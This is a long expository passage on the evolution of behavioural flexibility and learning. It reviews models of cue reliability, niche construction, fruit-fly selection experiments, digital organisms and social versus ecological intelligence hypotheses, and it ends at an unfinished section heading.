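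Draghi (2023), in *Bet-hedging via dispersal aids the evolution of plastic responses to unreliable cues*, modeled the contest between flexibility and a middling trait. Each generation lives in environment A, where the best trait value is $+1$, or environment B, where it is $-1$, with equal probability. The logarithm of fitness falls with the square of the mismatch between an organism's trait and the best value. A generalist with a trait of 0 always has a mismatch of 1. A flexible organism has no mismatch when its cue is right, which happens with probability $r$, and a mismatch of 2 when the cue is wrong. Since 2 squared is 4, the flexible organism does better only if

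$$4(1-r) < 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad r > 0.75$$

Draghi contrasts this with models in which individuals err independently, where a cue only has to be right more than half the time. Shared errors explain only part of the difference, because squaring the mismatch makes large mismatches disproportionately harmful even when errors are independent. If we keep Draghi's fitness function but make the errors independent, the cue has to be right about 54% of the time when selection is strong (a fitness curve of width 1) and about 73% when it is weak (a width of 3). Shared errors therefore matter most when a mistake is likely to be fatal.

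The 75% threshold is a particular problem for animals that rely on one cue. In another of Draghi's examples, the right response depends on which of two signals is larger, and each signal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. An animal that can detect only one signal does best by guessing that it is the larger one whenever it is above one half. This guess is right 75% of the time, no matter how precisely the animal measures the signal. An animal that used both signals could be right every time, but one that uses a single signal does only as well as the generalist, so selection doesn't favor the first step toward robust tracking.

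An organism can avoid this problem if it can respond partially. If a cue is right with probability $r$, the best response in Draghi's model is to move a fraction $2r - 1$ of the way toward the trait the cue indicates. For a cue that is right 70% of the time, that is 40% of the way. A partial response is a form of conservative bet-hedging, and it makes any cue better than chance worth using if using the cue does not itself reduce fitness. If more reliable cues carry a larger fitness penalty, early steps can still be harmful even when the finished system would be a large improvement.

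Dispersal also helps flexibility evolve, because relatives in different places don't all receive the same misleading cue. In Draghi's simulations, dispersal sped up the evolution of flexibility and made a population less likely to lose it when cues became less reliable. Spreading risk across a lineage can therefore help flexibility evolve as well as compete with it. In *When Unreliable Cues Are Good Enough*, Bergstrom, Donaldson-Matasci and Lachmann (2013) found that organisms with partly reliable information may do best by combining prediction with random variety. As Draghi explains their result, the right amount of variety depends on how much of the uncertainty is shared.

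### Why learning needs the right rate of change

The jellyfish's touch response is flexible, but the rule linking touch to swimming is innate. An animal that learns can acquire new rules during its life, which is useful in fewer circumstances. In *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, Dridi and Lehmann (2016) describe a consensus, which they trace to Stephens and to Kerr and Feldman among others, that learning evolves only if two conditions hold. The environment must change between generations, so that inherited responses go out of date, and it must be predictable within a lifetime, so that what an animal learns stays true long enough to be useful.

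Whether learning is better than an inherited response depends on how much the environment changes between generations and within a lifetime. Suppose an animal meets a certain berry ten times in its life, and the berry is either food or poison. A learner guesses the first time and then knows, so it is right 9.5 times out of 10 on average. If the berry never changes, an animal with the correct innate response is right all ten times, so learning has no advantage. If the berry changes only between generations, and inherited responses are wrong in more than one generation in twenty, the learner does better. But if the berry changes at random before every meeting, the learner does no better than guessing.

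Niemelä, Vainikka and colleagues (2012), in *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence...*, proposed a similar pattern for flexible behavior in general, as a verbal hypothesis without equations. They expect moderate environmental variation to favor flexible behavior, and very low or very high variation to favor stereotyped behavior. They add that how much variation is too much depends on how much information the animal can process, so the same habitat might be moderately variable for one species and too variable for another.

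How fast the environment changes also affects how fast an animal should learn. A long memory averages out noise but contains more outdated information. Lee, Flack and Krakauer modeled this trade-off in *Outsourcing Memory Through Niche Construction* (2022). According to the Santa Fe Institute, they found that the learning rate should scale with the square root of the rate of environmental change, so an animal should learn twice as fast if its environment changes four times as fast.

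A square root might arise if the error from noise is proportional to $1/T$, where $T$ is the length of memory, and the error from outdated information is proportional to $cT$, where $c$ is the rate of change. The total error is then smallest when $T$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{c}$.

In the simulations of *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, by contrast, the evolved learning rate did not depend on how often or how much the environment changed. The two results conflict only if they concern the same kind of change. An animal that has to keep up with changes during its life should learn faster when those changes are more frequent. But if the environment changes only between generations, a recent change is no reason for an animal to learn faster.

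Rapid change may also favor simpler organisms. *Fitness and Overfitness* (2025) treats evolution as a process that can overfit by adapting organisms to features of their environment that soon disappear. In this framework, selection matches an organism's complexity to that of its environment, but frequent change lowers the complexity that selection favors. Having many states and switching often between states can therefore have opposite effects on organisms' complexity, although people might call an environment with either property complex.

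### Many challenges in one lifetime

Dridi and Lehmann accept the consensus that learning evolves only if the environment is predictable within a lifetime, but they dispute that it must also differ between generations. They also point out that most earlier models compared learners with animals that could perform only one action. Learning more likely evolved in animals that already had innate responses to many things, so a model should show that learning can outperform those responses.

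In one model, an animal faces $N$ different challenges, such as predators and kinds of food, and each has a correct response that never changes. The animal has $M$ slots of memory. An innate slot holds a perfect response to one challenge. A learned slot holds an imperfect response to a challenge the animal has met recently, and the animal forgets the response if the challenge doesn't return soon enough. Challenges come in blocks of size $b$, for example one set at a feeding site and another at the nest. At each step, a new block replaces the current one with probability $c$.

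Suppose a mutant turns one innate slot into a learned one. It loses a perfect response to one challenge, but it can now respond better than chance whenever it meets any challenge without an innate response twice in a row. If $\pi_C$, $\pi_L$ and $\pi_U$ are the payoffs for correct, learned and random responses, the mutant spreads if

$$\left(\frac{c}{N} + \frac{1-c}{b}\right)(N - M + 1)(\pi_L - \pi_U) > \pi_C - \pi_U$$

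The first bracket is the probability of meeting the same challenge twice in a row, and the second is the number of challenges for which the mutant has no innate response.

In one example, there are 20 slots, blocks of 10 challenges, a 5% chance of a new block at each step, and payoffs of 10 for correct, 5.5 for learned and 1 for random responses. Learning then begins to spread when there are about 40 challenges. With 400, the left side of the condition is about 18 times the right. But if all 400 are in a single block, the condition fails, because the animal usually forgets a challenge before meeting it again. Learning is most useful when the world contains many challenges but the animal faces only a few of them at a time.

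Of these models, this one comes closest to testing heterogeneity in the sense of the environmental complexity thesis, because it varies the number of states that require different responses. But its conclusion depends heavily on the memory limit. Innate and learned responses compete for the same slots, which Dridi and Lehmann justify as a trade-off in physiological resources. If animals could store innate responses using far fewer resources than learned ones, the advantage of learning would shrink. Adding long-term memory, though, which the model leaves out, would make learning more useful.

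### From conditions to histories

To find out whether *Aglantha* evolved its touch response for the reasons in these models, a biologist would have to know how often its ancestors met predators, how much each kind of error harmed them and how well the first receptors worked. Turner and colleagues chose their numbers to illustrate the model and did not take any from measurements of jellyfish.

Measurements of living animals might not settle the question either. If Turner and colleagues are right, two populations could live among the same predators today, one with sharp senses and one with none, because their senses already differed when the predators became deadlier. Their present environment would not explain the difference. Selection experiments on fast-breeding organisms such as fruit flies avoid this problem because the researchers know each population's history.

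## The objection that organisms shape their own environments

Most of the models above take the environment as given. In the jellyfish model, for example, predators are present with probability $p$ no matter what the jellyfish do. But jellyfish that escape more often leave less food for their predators, so $p$ might fall as their senses improve. Bedau raised a similar objection to the model of flexible behavior in Godfrey-Smith's book. That model holds the environment fixed for all time and in effect has each organism face it alone.

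If organisms make the conditions they have to cope with, those conditions may not explain why the organisms are as they are. The mildest form of this objection to the environmental complexity thesis is that organisms alter the environment that selects them. A stronger form adds that we can't say what an animal's environment is until we have described the animal. The strongest form is that the animal's body had to be organized before anything at a distance could matter to it.

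### Organisms that change what selects them

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin is the best-known source of the objection. Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, criticize the picture of adaptation in which evolution shapes organisms to fit existing niches, as a locksmith cuts a key to fit a lock. They write this picture as two equations, with $O$ for the organism and $E$ for the environment:

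$$\frac{dO}{dt} = f(O, E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = g(E)$$

Here the organism's evolution depends on the environment, but the environment changes by laws of its own. Levins and Lewontin keep the first equation and replace the second with

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = g(O, E)$$

Beavers make ponds by felling trees and building dams. Organisms can also make their surroundings worse for themselves. White pines in New England cast such dense shade that their own seedlings can't grow under them, and hardwoods replace them.

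The sea lion shows how the two equations work together. Its ancestor was a land carnivore for which water was only a marginal habitat. Once the animal had evolved slightly to suit the water, water became a larger part of its environment. This changed the selection on the shape of its limbs, and the resulting changes in the animal made its environment more aquatic still.

John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman developed this idea into niche construction theory, according to which offspring inherit altered surroundings as well as genes. A dam can therefore affect selection on beavers that had no part in building it. Okasha, in *On Niche Construction and Extended Evolutionary Theory*, prefers a narrower use of the term. Bacteria that put oxygen into the atmosphere changed the world far more than beavers have, but he doubts that they constructed a niche in the same sense, because the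 change was such a remote consequence of their activity. The objection applies to an explanation of a lineage by its environment only if the organisms' changes to their surroundings affect selection on that same lineage.

Even when the effect does come back, $E$ still appears in the equation for the organism, so the environment is a cause of the organism's evolution, though not an independent one. That dependence makes the thesis harder to test. Suppose biologists find that species with more flexible behavior live in more varied environments. Varied environments may have selected for flexibility, but flexible animals may also have moved into more kinds of habitat and started eating more kinds of food.

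Levins and Lewontin go further and conclude that organisms construct every aspect of their environment. This seems too strong, since beavers don't cause winter. Levins and Lewontin defend the claim by arguing that how winter affects an animal depends on the animal, but this is different from an animal physically changing its surroundings, as beavers do by building dams.

### Which differences matter

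In Levins and Lewontin's example, the stones at the foot of a tree matter to a thrush, which breaks snail shells on them. They don't matter to a woodpecker, just as the grains of sand don't matter to a gull.

Organisms also change the pattern of variation that reaches them. An animal that stores fat turns an irregular supply of food into a steadier one. A bird that switches prey when its usual food becomes slightly scarcer does the opposite, turning a small fluctuation into a large change in its life. A record of weather and food supplies therefore doesn't, by itself, show the variation an animal has to deal with.

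The philosopher Denis Walsh builds a theory of evolution on this relation in *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015). He treats organisms as agents that pursue goals, and their surroundings as a set of affordances, meaning opportunities for action and obstacles to it. For example, a thrush can use a stone as an anvil. On this view, we can't list the affordances first and then ask how the organism adapted to them, because they change when the organism's abilities change.

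Godfrey-Smith (1996) anticipated much of this. In *On construction*, he described the organism's role in making its environment as the most important difference between Spencer's version of the thesis and Dewey's. He rejected what he called asymmetric externalism, the view that the environment explains the organism but never the reverse. But he also distinguished changing the world from changing one's relation to it. Seth quotes his example of an organism that evolves a way to detoxify a poison in its surroundings. The poison can no longer harm that organism, but the chemical is unchanged. If the organism had removed the chemical or altered it by spraying something on it, the organism would have constructed its environment in Godfrey-Smith's sense.

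Removing the poison and detoxifying it internally both protect the organism, but only removal protects every other species in the pond too.

Godfrey-Smith treats the thrush and its stones as a case of relevance rather than construction. He conceded that an organism helps determine which patterns in its environment are relevant to it, but he bet that those patterns would then explain other things about the organism. For example, the thrush's diet makes stones relevant, and the distribution of stones might then explain how well thrushes remember places. An internalist would bet that little is left to explain by that stage.

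Seth objects that we can't always separate the traits that make a pattern relevant from the traits that respond to it. He cites an experiment by Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, who evolved robots to tell triangles from squares. This seemingly difficult task became trivial when the robots' sensors could evolve too, because the robots came to detect only what they needed. The sensors determined what was relevant and were also a response to the task. This doesn't refute Godfrey-Smith's bet, but it means sensors can deal with environmental variety by filtering it out, leaving little for the rest of the system to do.

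Bedau objects that organisms that change only themselves usually end up changing the world too. He imagines agents searching for food on a grid. The food never moves or runs out, the agents can't detect one another, and all they can do is move and eat. Even these agents alter one another's environment, because only one can occupy a square at a time. Each move changes which squares are free for the agent's neighbors, and their moves do the same for it. Real animals interact in many more ways, as rivals, mates, predators and prey, and AI agents that train against copies of themselves also make one another's tasks harder as they improve. An organism that can detoxify a poison may spread into poisoned water and eat what others were living on there. Godfrey-Smith's distinction between changing oneself and changing the environment holds for a single change in a single organism, but in a population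 the two will often occur together.

To explain to Marshall why he no longer defends the thesis in an externalist form, Godfrey-Smith compares his book with Evan Thompson's *Mind in Life*, which treats living systems as specifying their own domains of interaction. Thompson accepts that much enters an organism from outside, but reinterprets it as having a form that the organism imposes. Godfrey-Smith thinks he made the same kind of mistake in the opposite direction. He acknowledged what organisms do to their environments, but treated it as no threat to an externalist explanation.

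### Did coordinating the body come first?

The objection as described so far requires an animal that can sense things at its own scale and act on them. In *The animal sensorimotor organization*, Keijzer and Arnellos (2017) ask how such animals evolved. Single-celled life is about 3.5 billion years old, but animals with complex, active bodies became visible only with the Cambrian explosion, about 542 million years ago. Multicellularity has evolved at least 13 separate times, but only the animal lineage produced large bodies that move about freely. We therefore can't assume that such bodies will evolve whenever they would be advantageous.

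Single cells and very small animals can swim by beating tiny hairs called cilia. Animals larger than a few millimeters mostly need muscle, which is much harder to coordinate. For example, to squirt water out of a balloon-like body, an animal has to contract much of its body at once while controlling the opening. Keijzer and Arnellos argue that early nervous systems evolved to solve this problem of internal coordination.

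Their account also explains how a body could begin to sense things much larger than a cell. In a sheet of connected cells, a contraction in one place changes the tension elsewhere, which individual cells can register. Touching an object also changes the pattern of tension, so the tissue that moves the body can detect the object's shape. More complex senses could develop from there.

Sponges come close to having this organization. They have no nerves or true muscle, but they contract to expel sediment from their canals. But a signal takes half an hour to an hour to travel through the whole sponge, and sponge bodies have no standard shape. Jellyfish have a standard body, muscle and nerves, and can contract quickly enough to swim.

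This is a problem for the comparison between the two jellyfish in Turner and colleagues' model. Even the jellyfish without touch receptors, which swims all the time, has to coordinate the contractions of its bell. The model shows when such an animal would benefit from a sensor, but it assumes the coordination that Keijzer and Arnellos want to explain.

They suggest that this ability became useful when animals began to eat large pieces of food, which they had to position themselves over or take into a gut. If food was plentiful and easy to find, the environment could have been quite simple. A defender of the thesis could reply that the animals still needed to behave differently when food was within reach and when it wasn't. But that small amount of variety explains very little about such a complicated body, because most of the difficulty lay in getting the cells to act together.

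I don't think this refutes the thesis, and Keijzer and Arnellos call parts of their account speculative. Living sponges and jellyfish may not resemble the animals of the time. Bacteria also respond to their surroundings without muscles or nerves, and Lyon argues that the thesis works well for them. The challenge therefore concerns how control began at the scale of an animal's body. It would be stronger with evidence that coordinated contraction evolved before senses that work at a distance, and in places where food was abundant and evenly spread. Environmental complexity could still explain what animals later did with their new bodies.

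### Veit's trade-offs

The philosopher Walter Veit tries to combine the two sides in *Complexity and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2022). His thesis applies Godfrey-Smith's wording to consciousness: "The function of consciousness is to enable the agent to respond to pathological complexity." Pathological complexity is the difficulty of the trade-offs an organism faces over its life as it divides time and energy among feeding, avoiding danger, growing and reproducing. The term has little to do with illness. Veit proposes to measure this complexity by counting the parameters and constraints in the mathematical problem of finding the organism's best strategy.

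Both the environment and the body contribute to this difficulty. An animal that can do three things has 243 possible sequences of five actions, while one that can do ten has 100,000, even if they live in the same place. Veit argues that the number of possible actions grew rapidly in the Cambrian, and that feelings of good and bad evolved as a common currency for comparing them.

We can separate Veit's account of complexity from his claims about consciousness. An animal whose surroundings never change may still need flexible behavior, because it may do best to feed when its reserves are low and breed when they are high. The environmental complexity thesis, read strictly, doesn't cover this case, but Veit's account does.

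Complexity is hard to measure consistently under Veit's thesis. Veit notes that behavioral ecologists limit the actions in their models to keep the calculations manageable. Two researchers who chose different limits could assign different levels of complexity to the same animal. Godfrey-Smith's thesis has a similar problem, since researchers have to decide which states of the environment to count.

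Veit (2025), in *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, answers four critics, one of whom doubts that consciousness is an adaptation at all. If that critic is right, consciousness has no function in the sense Veit needs, however we measure complexity. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2025) restate the environment-first view in a short commentary, *Complex brains allow functioning in a complex environment by using information*. They argue that researchers who catalog the neural traits of different species also need to know what selected for those traits, and that they can find the answer in the variety of an animal's environment and the reliability of its information. They don't settle how much of that variety the animals produced themselves.

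### A burrow in variable weather

A hypothetical burrowing animal shows where the explanations differ. Some nights are freezing and others are mild, and the animal should burn extra fuel on freezing nights and save it on mild ones. As in the previous section's models, the stake is 10 on freezing nights and 6 on mild ones, both averaged over all nights. An animal that can't tell the nights apart does best to burn extra fuel every night, which loses it the 6 at stake on mild nights.

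A perfect temperature sensor would prevent this loss, at a cost of 2. A burrow costs 1 to dig and reduces both stakes by 80%, so an animal in a burrow without a sensor loses 1.2 from using the wrong amount of fuel. The total losses are then:

| | No burrow | Burrow |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Sensor | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Whether the sensor or digging evolves first, a mutant that adds the other trait does worse. It loses 3.0, compared with 2.0 for the sensor alone and 2.2 for digging alone. As long as mutants differ in only one trait at a time and the burrow has no other benefits, two populations can live in the same weather indefinitely, one with sensors and the other with burrows.

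An explanation based only on the weather predicts that both populations will have the same temperature control. If burrow construction also matters, their temperature control should depend on which trait evolved first, and good burrowers should have simpler responses to cold than poor burrowers in the same climate. Burrows could also make life more complex in other ways, because burrowers may need abilities that other animals don't, such as finding the entrance quickly when a predator appears.

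An externalist can reply that we should measure the temperature inside the burrow, which varies little and so explains why the animal has no sensor. This is a good reply, but the temperature is steady because these animals dig burrows. The steady temperature is part of the environment an animal is born into, but over many generations it is a product of the lineage. This fits what Godfrey-Smith told Marshall, that externalist explanations can succeed on one time-scale and fail on another.

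Field measurements could show whether temperature control varies with the weather on the surface or with conditions underground. If even the best burrowers have more elaborate control where surface weather is more variable, their burrows have made little difference. If control varies with conditions underground, the weather alone is a poor explanation. Family trees of related species could help show whether burrowing came before or after the loss of temperature control.

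Neither kind of evidence would show whether it matters that the animals made the conditions themselves. To test this, researchers could breed two populations of a small burrowing species for many generations. In one population, the builders, offspring would inherit their parents' burrows. In the other, the tenants, researchers would destroy the burrows each generation and assign the offspring copies of the builders' burrows at random. Both populations would live in the same range of conditions, but a tenant's digging would have no effect on where its descendants lived.

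If temperature control evolved the same way in the builders and the tenants, the thesis would need only a correct measurement of the conditions, whoever produced them. But among the builders, the descendants of good diggers would keep living in sheltered burrows and could lose their sensors, while the descendants of poor diggers would still need them. Random assignment of burrows would prevent that split among the tenants. If the two populations diverged like this, researchers would have to explain the animals and their burrows together, as Levins and Lewontin do with their paired equations.

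## Selection experiments with flies, fish and digital organisms

In a selection experiment, the researchers decide what conditions each generation faces, and nothing the animals do changes the conditions their descendants will face. If populations from the same stock evolve flexible behavior under one set of conditions but not under another, the difference in conditions is very likely the cause.

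### Flies that remember a bitter taste

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, kept flies for 51 generations (about two years) in conditions that should favor good learners. They set up eight experimental and eight control populations from the descendants of 2,000 flies caught in Basel.

In each generation, 150 flies from each population spent nine hours in a dark cage with two dishes of jelly, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one of the jellies in the experimental cages also contained quinine, which is bitter, and the flies laid hardly any eggs on it. The researchers put in fresh dishes without quinine after three hours and again after six. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had not been bitter. A fly therefore left more offspring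 if it learned which fruit had been bitter and still avoided it hours later.

Mery and Kawecki made pineapple bitter with quinine in one generation and orange in the next, so an inherited preference for either fruit would be wrong half the time. They bred the control populations on the same schedule, from eggs on orange in one generation and on pineapple in the next, but never gave them quinine, so these flies had no way to tell which fruit's eggs would be used.

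At first, the quinine had no detectable effect on where the experimental flies laid their eggs later in the day. From about generation 15, they consistently laid more eggs on the correct fruit than the control flies did. The control flies still showed no response when the researchers gave them the same training at generations 23 and 46. Without training, the two groups had the same preferences, so selection had not simply changed which fruit the flies liked.

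Mery's thesis, *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), includes this experiment and estimates that by generation 23 better learning gave the flies a 15% advantage in geometric mean fitness. A small change in behavior can produce an advantage of that size. Suppose that flies that don't learn always lay 60% of their eggs on orange. Their success then alternates between 0.60 and 0.40, with a geometric mean of 0.49. If learning adds 7 percentage points in every generation, those values rise to 0.67 and 0.47, and the geometric mean rises to 0.56, about 15% higher.

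In later tests, after one 45-minute session with a bitter fruit jelly, the selected flies avoided that fruit, while control flies needed three sessions for pineapple and five for orange. After seven sessions the two groups responded equally strongly. The selected flies also remembered for longer, and still avoided the fruit three hours after five sessions, while the control flies showed no effect after two hours. The selected flies were no better at detecting diluted fruit juice, so sharper senses probably don't explain the difference. They also learned about apple and tomato, which the researchers had never used in selection.

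The control flies could also learn if they had enough training. Selection made flies learn faster and remember longer, so the experiment is evidence about how an existing ability to learn improves, not about how it began.

### Varying change and reliability separately

Both groups of flies lived in a changing environment, but only the group with a useful cue evolved better learning. This agrees with the models in which variation favors flexibility only if animals have reliable cues. But the experiment is a weak test of those models, because the control flies had nothing to learn from. The experimental flies had close to ideal conditions for learning, since the right choice changed every generation and the quinine was always a reliable cue.

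Most environments are somewhere in between. In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) therefore took populations of fruit flies and separately varied how reliable a fly's experience was and how fixed the best choice was from one generation to the next.

A simple calculation shows why the two need separating. Let $F$ be the proportion of generations in which the usual best choice really is best, and $R$ the proportion of cases in which experience points to the right choice. If we count only how often each fly chooses correctly, a fly with the best innate preference is right with probability $F$ and a fly that follows its experience is right with probability $R$. Learning is then better only if

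$$R > F$$

Suppose orange is the better fruit in 80% of generations ($F$ = 0.8). If experience correctly identifies the better fruit 90% of the time ($R$ = 0.9), flies should learn, but if it does so only 70% of the time, they should ignore it and always choose orange, even though the better fruit sometimes changes. In Mery and Kawecki's experiment, $F$ was 0.5 for both groups, while $R$ was 1 for the selected flies and at most 0.5 for the controls.

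The flies evolved much as this reasoning predicts. They became better at learning when experience was reliable and the best choice changed, while selection favored unlearned preferences when experience was unreliable and the best choice stayed the same.

Reliability also affects what animals learn about. Rats readily learn to avoid a taste that comes before sickness, but not one that comes before an electric shock. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) tested whether selection could produce such biases. They paired an unpleasant taste with either color or odor for dozens of generations, according to the review *Origins of Knowledge*. Some populations evolved to learn about odor better than color, and others the reverse (UMSL, 2014).

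Flies that evolve better learning may have improved only at learning from certain cues. Mery and Kawecki's flies transferred their ability to new fruits, apple and tomato, but these also differ in smell and taste, the only cues that could guide the flies in the darkness where they had evolved. These experiments show selection improving particular kinds of learning, whereas the environmental complexity thesis is about cognition in general.

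Mery's thesis also reports that learning can evolve in a constant environment, where one choice is always best. Models that predict selection will favor innate responses there usually compare learners with animals that already have the right response. A real population may need many generations to evolve that response, and flies that learn can do well in the meantime.

Learning affects how fast the innate response evolves. If flies with a poor innate preference can learn to choose correctly, they leave nearly as many offspring as flies with a good one, so selection for the good preference is weak. But learning can also help a population in a new environment benefit from innate preferences that would be useless by themselves. Kawecki's *Evolutionary ecology of learning* describes the fly experiments as the first direct evidence that learning can speed up genetic change in some circumstances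 and slow it down in others.

Selection for learning can also fail. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, a more recent study of fruit flies, found changes in climbing instead. Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved flies during the pandemic shutdown, according to its website, Cognition on the Wing. It had already used some of them to study the costs of learning and the mechanisms of memory, and it still has a large amount of data to analyze.

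### What learning and larger brains cost

In the mathematical models, the modeler chooses how much of a burden a sensor or a memory is. Selection experiments can measure that burden by breeding animals for better learning and checking whether other traits get worse as learning improves.

Mery compared larvae from five selected and five control populations and found that the selected larvae were worse at competing with other larvae. Competition matters to fruit flies because they lay many eggs on small patches of food that don't last. Inbreeding within the small selected populations might have weakened their larvae, so Mery also crossed the selected populations with one another and the control populations with one another. The difference remained. The larvae had not yet faced the learning task, so the disadvantage came from having the ability to learn, whether or not the fly ever used it.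 Mery also reports a separate disadvantage that affects flies only when they learn.

The selected flies also died younger. Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Ability and Longevity*, tested for the same trade-off in reverse, using flies that other researchers had selected for long life. Early in life, these flies learned almost 40% less well than the comparison flies, although the difference disappeared with age. Because selection on either trait reduced the other, the trade-off is less likely to be an accident of one set of populations. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies that adapted to poor larval food also became worse learners. Kawecki suggests that such trade-offs may be one reason wild flies haven't evolved to learn as well as they could.

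The trade-offs of better learning may be much smaller in other species. The parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* lays its eggs in fly pupae and can learn to associate a color with them. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* describes an experiment in which females found pupae on a yellow or a blue background. A day later, the researchers placed each wasp in a tube with one yellow end and one blue end, and bred only from those that went to the color they had been trained on. Learning improved in all four selected lines within ten generations, with no consistent change in four control lines. *What are the costs of learning?* reports only modest trade-offs in the selected lines.

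The wasp researchers chose which wasps to breed by their performance in a test, so the experiment can't show that a wasp's normal surroundings would favor learning. Mery and Kawecki's design was closer to natural selection. A fly in their cages could leave more offspring either by learning better or by laying more eggs on both fruits, and better learning would not have spread if it had reduced egg-laying too much.

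Experiments on brain size have the same limit as the wasp experiment. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred guppies for large or small brains relative to body size. After two generations, the brains of the two groups differed by about 9%. Large-brained females did better in a numerical learning test, but large-brained fish, especially males, had smaller guts, and the large-brained lines produced fewer offspring. This is good evidence that larger brains have benefits and drawbacks. The experiment did not test whether a variable environment would make larger brains evolve, because the researchers selected for brain size directly.

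### Evolution in simulated worlds

Digital organisms can start a selection experiment with much less than flies, which already have a brain, a memory and a sense of taste. Researchers can also run thousands of generations of digital organisms and then examine how the survivors work.

*Neuroevolution Results in Emergence of Short-Term Memory for Goal-Directed Behavior* (Lakhman and Burtsev, 2012) describes simulated agents whose world is a row of eight switches. At each step an agent can flip one switch, and it earns a reward when it completes certain sequences. A small neural network controls each agent and receives the positions of all eight switches. The network doesn't change during the agent's 250-step life, but it evolves over 5,000 generations in a population of 250.

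In some worlds, switches also flipped at random, about 17 times per lifetime. Agents that evolved in these worlds earned more reward than those that evolved in undisturbed ones, and usually had a wider range of behavior. The row of switches has 256 possible states in both kinds of world, but an agent in an undisturbed world can settle into one routine and never encounter most of them. Random flips interrupt the routine, so agents that respond well in more states have an advantage.

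Lakhman and Burtsev also found that performance fell sharply when random changes became too frequent, though they don't show the data. This agrees with the models in which flexibility is most useful at moderate rates of change. The comparison of rewards is less clear, because random changes may have helped the agents directly by moving them out of poor routines, whatever their abilities. To rule this out, researchers would have to test both groups of agents in both kinds of world.

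The agents also evolved short-term memory. They could act differently in identical states depending on what had happened at least four steps earlier. This was useful partly because their own actions changed the environment they had to deal with. A reward took 30 steps to recover after an agent collected it, so an agent could do well by alternating between two routes.

In a simulation that bears on robust tracking, Seth evolved controllers for robots that had to find their way home. The controllers evolved to use only one kind of sensor when the sensors were reliable, but to combine several when they were noisy. This fits Sterelny's claim that unreliable cues favor the use of more than one.

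Seth also connects the thesis to the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby proposed in 1956. It says that an agent can keep its condition steady in a varied environment only by varying its responses. If each response turns different disturbances into different outcomes, we can write the law as

$$H(O) \ge H(D) - H(R)$$

where $H$ measures variety in bits, $D$ stands for disturbances, $R$ for responses and $O$ for outcomes. For example, eight equally likely disturbances have 3 bits of variety. An agent with only two responses can remove at most 1 bit, so at least four different outcomes remain. This makes the claim of necessity in the thesis precise, but it sets a minimum only on the variety of responses. It doesn't say how complicated the mechanism that produces them must be.

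Seth cites simulations by Fletcher, Zwick and Bedau in which agents searched a grid for resources. The researchers changed how the resources were spread and measured the variety of both the environment and the agents' rules for responding to it. As the agents adapted, the variety of their responses approached that of the environment. The agents also ended up with the same rules, which suggests that the variety of their responses was an adaptation and not leftover random differences.

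Memory can also evolve without being useful. In another of Seth's simulations, pairs of agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or to take advantage of each other, and he added random errors at different points in the game. Ashby's law predicted which errors would favor longer memories, so Seth could separate memory that evolved because it helped from memory that increased for other reasons. The thesis is a claim about function, so it depends on this distinction, which biologists can rarely make so clearly in living animals.

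Anselmo Pontes and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, studied how learning begins, starting with digital organisms that could neither move nor learn. The organisms evolved to follow trails of nutrients, some of which contained cues about which way to turn. Cues whose meaning stayed the same across generations favored reflexes, while cues whose meaning changed between generations but held for part of a lifetime favored learning. Learning needed both kinds of cue because it evolved out of the simpler reflexes, which could not have evolved without stable patterns in the environment.

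### From two years to millions

Laboratory results can carry over to less artificial conditions. In *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions*, researchers trained flies with bitter jelly and then let them search for baited traps in a greenhouse. Learning had about as much effect on where the flies went as it did in the laboratory.

Extending the results to the past is much harder. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, point out that the relevant kinds of change can be difficult to identify and measure even in the present. Much of what a biologist would need to know about the past is unknowable.

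Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2020), in *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior*, describe one such larger hypothesis, that an unstable climate in East Africa favored flexible behavior in human ancestors. In their framework, the animals' new abilities change their food supply, predators and social lives, and these changes favor further abilities. The fly experiments can't test this feedback because each generation of Mery and Kawecki's flies grew up on the same cornmeal and then met orange and pineapple in an order the researchers chose, however well its parents had learned.

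## Comparisons across species: social life against food and habitat

For long-lived animals, biologists compare existing species to see which ways of life go with which abilities. Breeding monkeys for 50 generations in two kinds of forest to see which kind produces larger brains would take too long. Much of the comparative work tests whether the hardest part of an animal's environment is its social life or its food and habitat.

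According to the social intelligence hypothesis, the hardest part of an animal's environment is the other members of its species. The primatologist Alison Jolly proposed a version of it in 1966, after watching lemurs in Madagascar, and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey developed it ten years later. Humphrey compared social life to chess, because each player's move changes what the other will do next. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten later emphasized deception and wrote of Machiavellian intelligence. Some of an animal's companions and rivals gain by misleading it, as in Sterelny's hostile environments. They also evolve, so if clever monkeys leave more offspring, each generation faces cleverer rivals than the last.

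The ecological intelligence hypothesis attributes large brains to the demands of getting food rather than social life. A monkey that eats leaves can find them almost anywhere, but ripe fruit grows on scattered trees for short periods. Other foods are inside shells or under bark, and the animal has to work out how to extract them. *Primate comparative neuroscience using magnetic resonance imaging* describes a view that early primates fed on insects, nectar and flowers at the ends of small branches, where food was rich in calories but volatile in supply. The related cognitive buffer hypothesis holds that large brains protect animals against environmental change in general, because an animal that can invent new ways to feed is less likely to starve when the old ways fail.

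### How a comparative study works

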